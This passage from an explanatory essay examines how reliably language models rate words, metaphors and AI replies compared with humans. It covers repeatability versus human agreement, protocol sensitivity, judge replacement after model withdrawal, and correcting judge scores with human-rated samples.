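| Imageability, Italian | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The correlations between API sessions measure repeatability. With the randomness turned off, the second session is nearly the same calculation as the first, so a high correlation doesn't show whether people would agree with the ratings. For imageability in English, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with its own earlier ratings but only 0.37 with people's ratings.

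Mangiaterra and colleagues also tested whether model ratings could replace human ones in published analyses. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings were about as good as human ratings at predicting how quickly people decided that a metaphor made sense. But in the simpler of two analyses of brain responses to Italian metaphors, human ratings of imageability predicted the size of the response and GPT-4o's didn't, even though the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65.

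The models also tended to give familiar metaphors lower ratings than people did, which the correlations don't show.

Pissani and colleagues tested eight models whose weights are public, on 300 two-word metaphors such as "sharp mind". Each model rated every metaphor three times. The table gives the range across the eight models:

| Quality | Reliability over three runs | Correlation with human norms |
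|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, in a sentence | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| Metaphoricity (figurative rather than literal) | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Concreteness | 0.82 to 0.97 | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Aptness (how well the image fits), in a sentence | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| Constituency (which word carries the metaphor) | 0.51 to 0.98 | 0.05 to 0.81 |

They conclude that models do best on familiarity and metaphoricity, which they link to how often words occur together, and worse on qualities that require relating one word to the other. The results for aptness support this. Noise in the human norms, which had a reliability of 0.78, can't explain the low correlations. Correcting for noise in both sets of ratings raises even the highest correlation only from 0.46 to about 0.55.

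Constituency doesn't fit the conclusion as well. Five of the eight models correlated with people at 0.69 or more, which equals or exceeds what most models achieved on familiarity. Two others were close to zero. One of these, a Mistral model, had a reliability of 0.87 but a correlation with people of 0.07, so it gave nearly the same wrong answers each time.

Model ratings worked less well for small sets of items. An earlier experiment with 24 of the metaphors had found three effects of aptness and concreteness on how people understand them. When Pissani and colleagues replaced the human ratings with model ratings, one model reproduced the effect of aptness on accuracy, three reproduced its effect on response times, and none reproduced the effect of concreteness.

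They also tested whether the models' success with familiarity would extend to metaphors in which the verb is figurative. Ratings from gpt-oss-120b had correlated with people's at 0.74 on the two-word metaphors, but the correlation was only 0.18 on 24 of the verb metaphors. With so few items, the true figure could be as high as about 0.5, which would still be a clear drop.

### Two models can disagree as two raters do

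Language models differ both in how they use a scale overall and in how they rate particular items. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) separated these differences by having ten language models rate over 100,000 words on 14 qualities. They used the additive model for human ratings, with language models as the raters. Each language model rated every word five times, so that the model-by-word interaction could be separated from noise. On average, differences between words that all the language models shared made up 32.1% of the variance, and the interaction made up 16.9%. The rest came from noise and from some language models scoring higher than others overall.

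As with human raters, subtracting a constant doesn't remove the interaction. If two laboratories used different models and averaged out all the noise, their word scores would correlate at about 32.1 ÷ (32.1 + 16.9), or 0.66. This is rough because the percentages are averages over 14 qualities. The interaction was 4.8% for valence but 34.0% for how strongly people associate a word with one gender.

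The models' average correlations with human norms ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. Kriegmair and Wulff also found that averaging several randomly sampled answers, instead of using a single fixed answer, raised every model's correlation slightly, by 0.03 on average. Using a single fixed answer makes model ratings easiest to repeat, but slightly less like human ratings.

### Model judges of AI outputs

Developers already use language models to judge other models' replies. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judges on 20 datasets. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.50 for graded ratings and an average kappa of 0.28 for categories, but its agreement with humans varied widely between tasks. Its kappa was 0.84 for judging which of two replies followed an instruction better, but −0.22 with the crowd's safety labels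 in DICES-350.

All six models in the main comparison had negative kappas on these labels. The team replaced invalid answers, such as refusals, with random ones, but this can't explain the negative values because random answers would pull kappa towards zero. The models may judge safety very differently from people, or the prompt may not have matched the labels. A typical human rater also agreed only loosely with the combined crowd label, with a kappa of 0.32.

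The models' ratings were closer to people's ratings on human-written text than on text written by other models, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use models to rate AI outputs. The two kinds of text came from different tasks, though, which may explain some of the gap.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better on many of the tasks. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that when GPT models stated their confidence as a number, their judgements of summaries moved steadily closer to experts' ratings from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

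### The same judge with a different protocol

A model judge's scores can also depend heavily on how a laboratory asks for them. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four models write treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, then had the same models score all the recommendations on seven questions, such as whether the dose was right.

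Under one protocol, the judges gave each recommendation a score from 0 to 100 for each question. Under the other, they scored each item on a checklist written for that patient as 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers converted the total to a percentage of the maximum.

| | Direct score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, by question | 74 to 78 | 27 to 66 |
| Advantage of recommendations written with reference documents | 10 to 17 points | 20 to 72 points |
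| Gemma-4's recommendations compared with Qwen-3.5's | Higher | Lower |

The checklist lowered one judge's average by 22 points and another's by 46. A hospital that required an average of 70 would accept the recommendations on every question without the checklist and reject them all with it. No constant adjustment could convert one set of scores into the other, because the drop ranged from 8 points on one question to 50 on another. The largest drop was on a question about Korean insurance rules, which the judges may not have known without the checklist.

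This doesn't show that the checklist scores were more accurate. Baek and colleagues changed the information and the answer format together, and they didn't compare either set of scores with clinicians' ratings. The larger advantage for recommendations written with reference documents is also partly a result of using the checklist, because those recommendations were more likely to cover its points.

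### Repeatable scores and human disagreement

Suppose 70 of 100 people give the antidepressant reply a 2 for harm and 30 give it a 5. The average is 2.9 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. A model that answers 3 every time is close to the average, but its scores have a standard deviation of zero. A developer who saw only those scores could conclude that the reply is moderately harmful and uncontroversial, although 30 of the 100 people find it extremely harmful.

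Adding randomness would make the model's answers vary, but not necessarily in the way people's answers do. A model whose answers are split between 2 and 3 would still not represent the people who chose 5. Asking it many times also doesn't remove an error that it makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that combining repeated judgements added little when their errors were correlated.

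A model's average ratings can also match those of the wrong population. Mangiaterra and colleagues cite studies in which models' ratings were closer to young adults' ratings than to older people's, and fitted children and people outside Europe less well. If nurses and crowd workers rank replies differently, one set of model scores can't match both groups. A laboratory could ask the model to answer as a nurse would, but would need nurses' ratings to check whether that worked.

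### When a provider changes or withdraws the model

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT the following month (OpenAI, 2026). Mangiaterra and colleagues had used the model in June 2025. It remained available through the API at that time, but once OpenAI shuts a model down completely, the standard API no longer accepts requests for it, and nobody outside the company can repeat a study that used it.

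A newer model may not support the same method. The weighted ratings for metaphors required the probabilities of the model's most likely answers. Hsiao reports that Google's Gemini models stopped providing these with version 3.0 Pro, that Anthropic's Claude models never provided them, and that recent GPT models do so only in some configurations. The same prompt can also affect newer models differently. When Hsiao told models to be less confident and to argue both sides before judging whether a text was accurate, models from early 2025 or before became 1.8 percentage points less accurate on average, while later ones became 0.7 points more accurate.

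A laboratory can avoid some of these problems by saving a copy of a model with public weights. The saved model's ratings would follow the same standard for years, which is useful for tracking progress. But they wouldn't change if people came to expect more from chatbots.

Laboratories that have to switch judges can test the new one on a fixed set of replies first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends different responses to different kinds of change. Suppose an old judge and three possible replacements score the same replies for harm:

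| Reply | Old judge | Replacement A | Replacement B | Replacement C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal remedy for a cold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Antidepressant reply | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Advice to stop taking insulin | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Replacement A scores everything one point higher, so subtracting 1 makes its scores comparable with the old ones. B ranks the replies in a different order, so the laboratory would have to rescore its older replies with B. C's scores don't distinguish between the replies, so the laboratory shouldn't use them.

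### What human-rated reference items would add

Comparing two judges doesn't require human ratings, but it can't show which judge's ratings are closer to people's. If B ranks the herbal remedy reply above the antidepressant reply, it may be making a new mistake or correcting one the old judge made. Human norms for the same replies would help settle this, and would remain available after the provider withdrew the old judge.

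As with human raters, rescoring fixed reference items helps to show whether a chatbot's harm score rose because the chatbot changed or because the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem by deliberately changing a judge, for example by telling it to choose the lower score when two scores seem to fit.

A laboratory should check the judge separately for each topic and level of harm, and compare its scores with the full distribution of human ratings as well as the average. The laboratory should also use some hidden items, in case the judge has memorised the public norms.

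People also need to rate some of the new replies, because a judge that does well on the reference items may be too lenient with a different kind of output. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 new replies an average harm rating of 2.6, and people rate a random 200 of them 0.4 points higher, on average, than the judge did. The laboratory can then estimate the average human rating of all 10,000 replies as 3.0.

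If the gaps between the human and model scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, this estimate has a standard error of 0.057. If the replies' average human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, human ratings of the 200 replies alone would give a standard error of 0.085, and people would have to rate 450 replies to bring it down to 0.057. Using the model would save more than half of the human ratings, even though the average of its scores was wrong. But its score for any one reply could be off by a point or more, so the laboratory couldn't publish those scores as norms.
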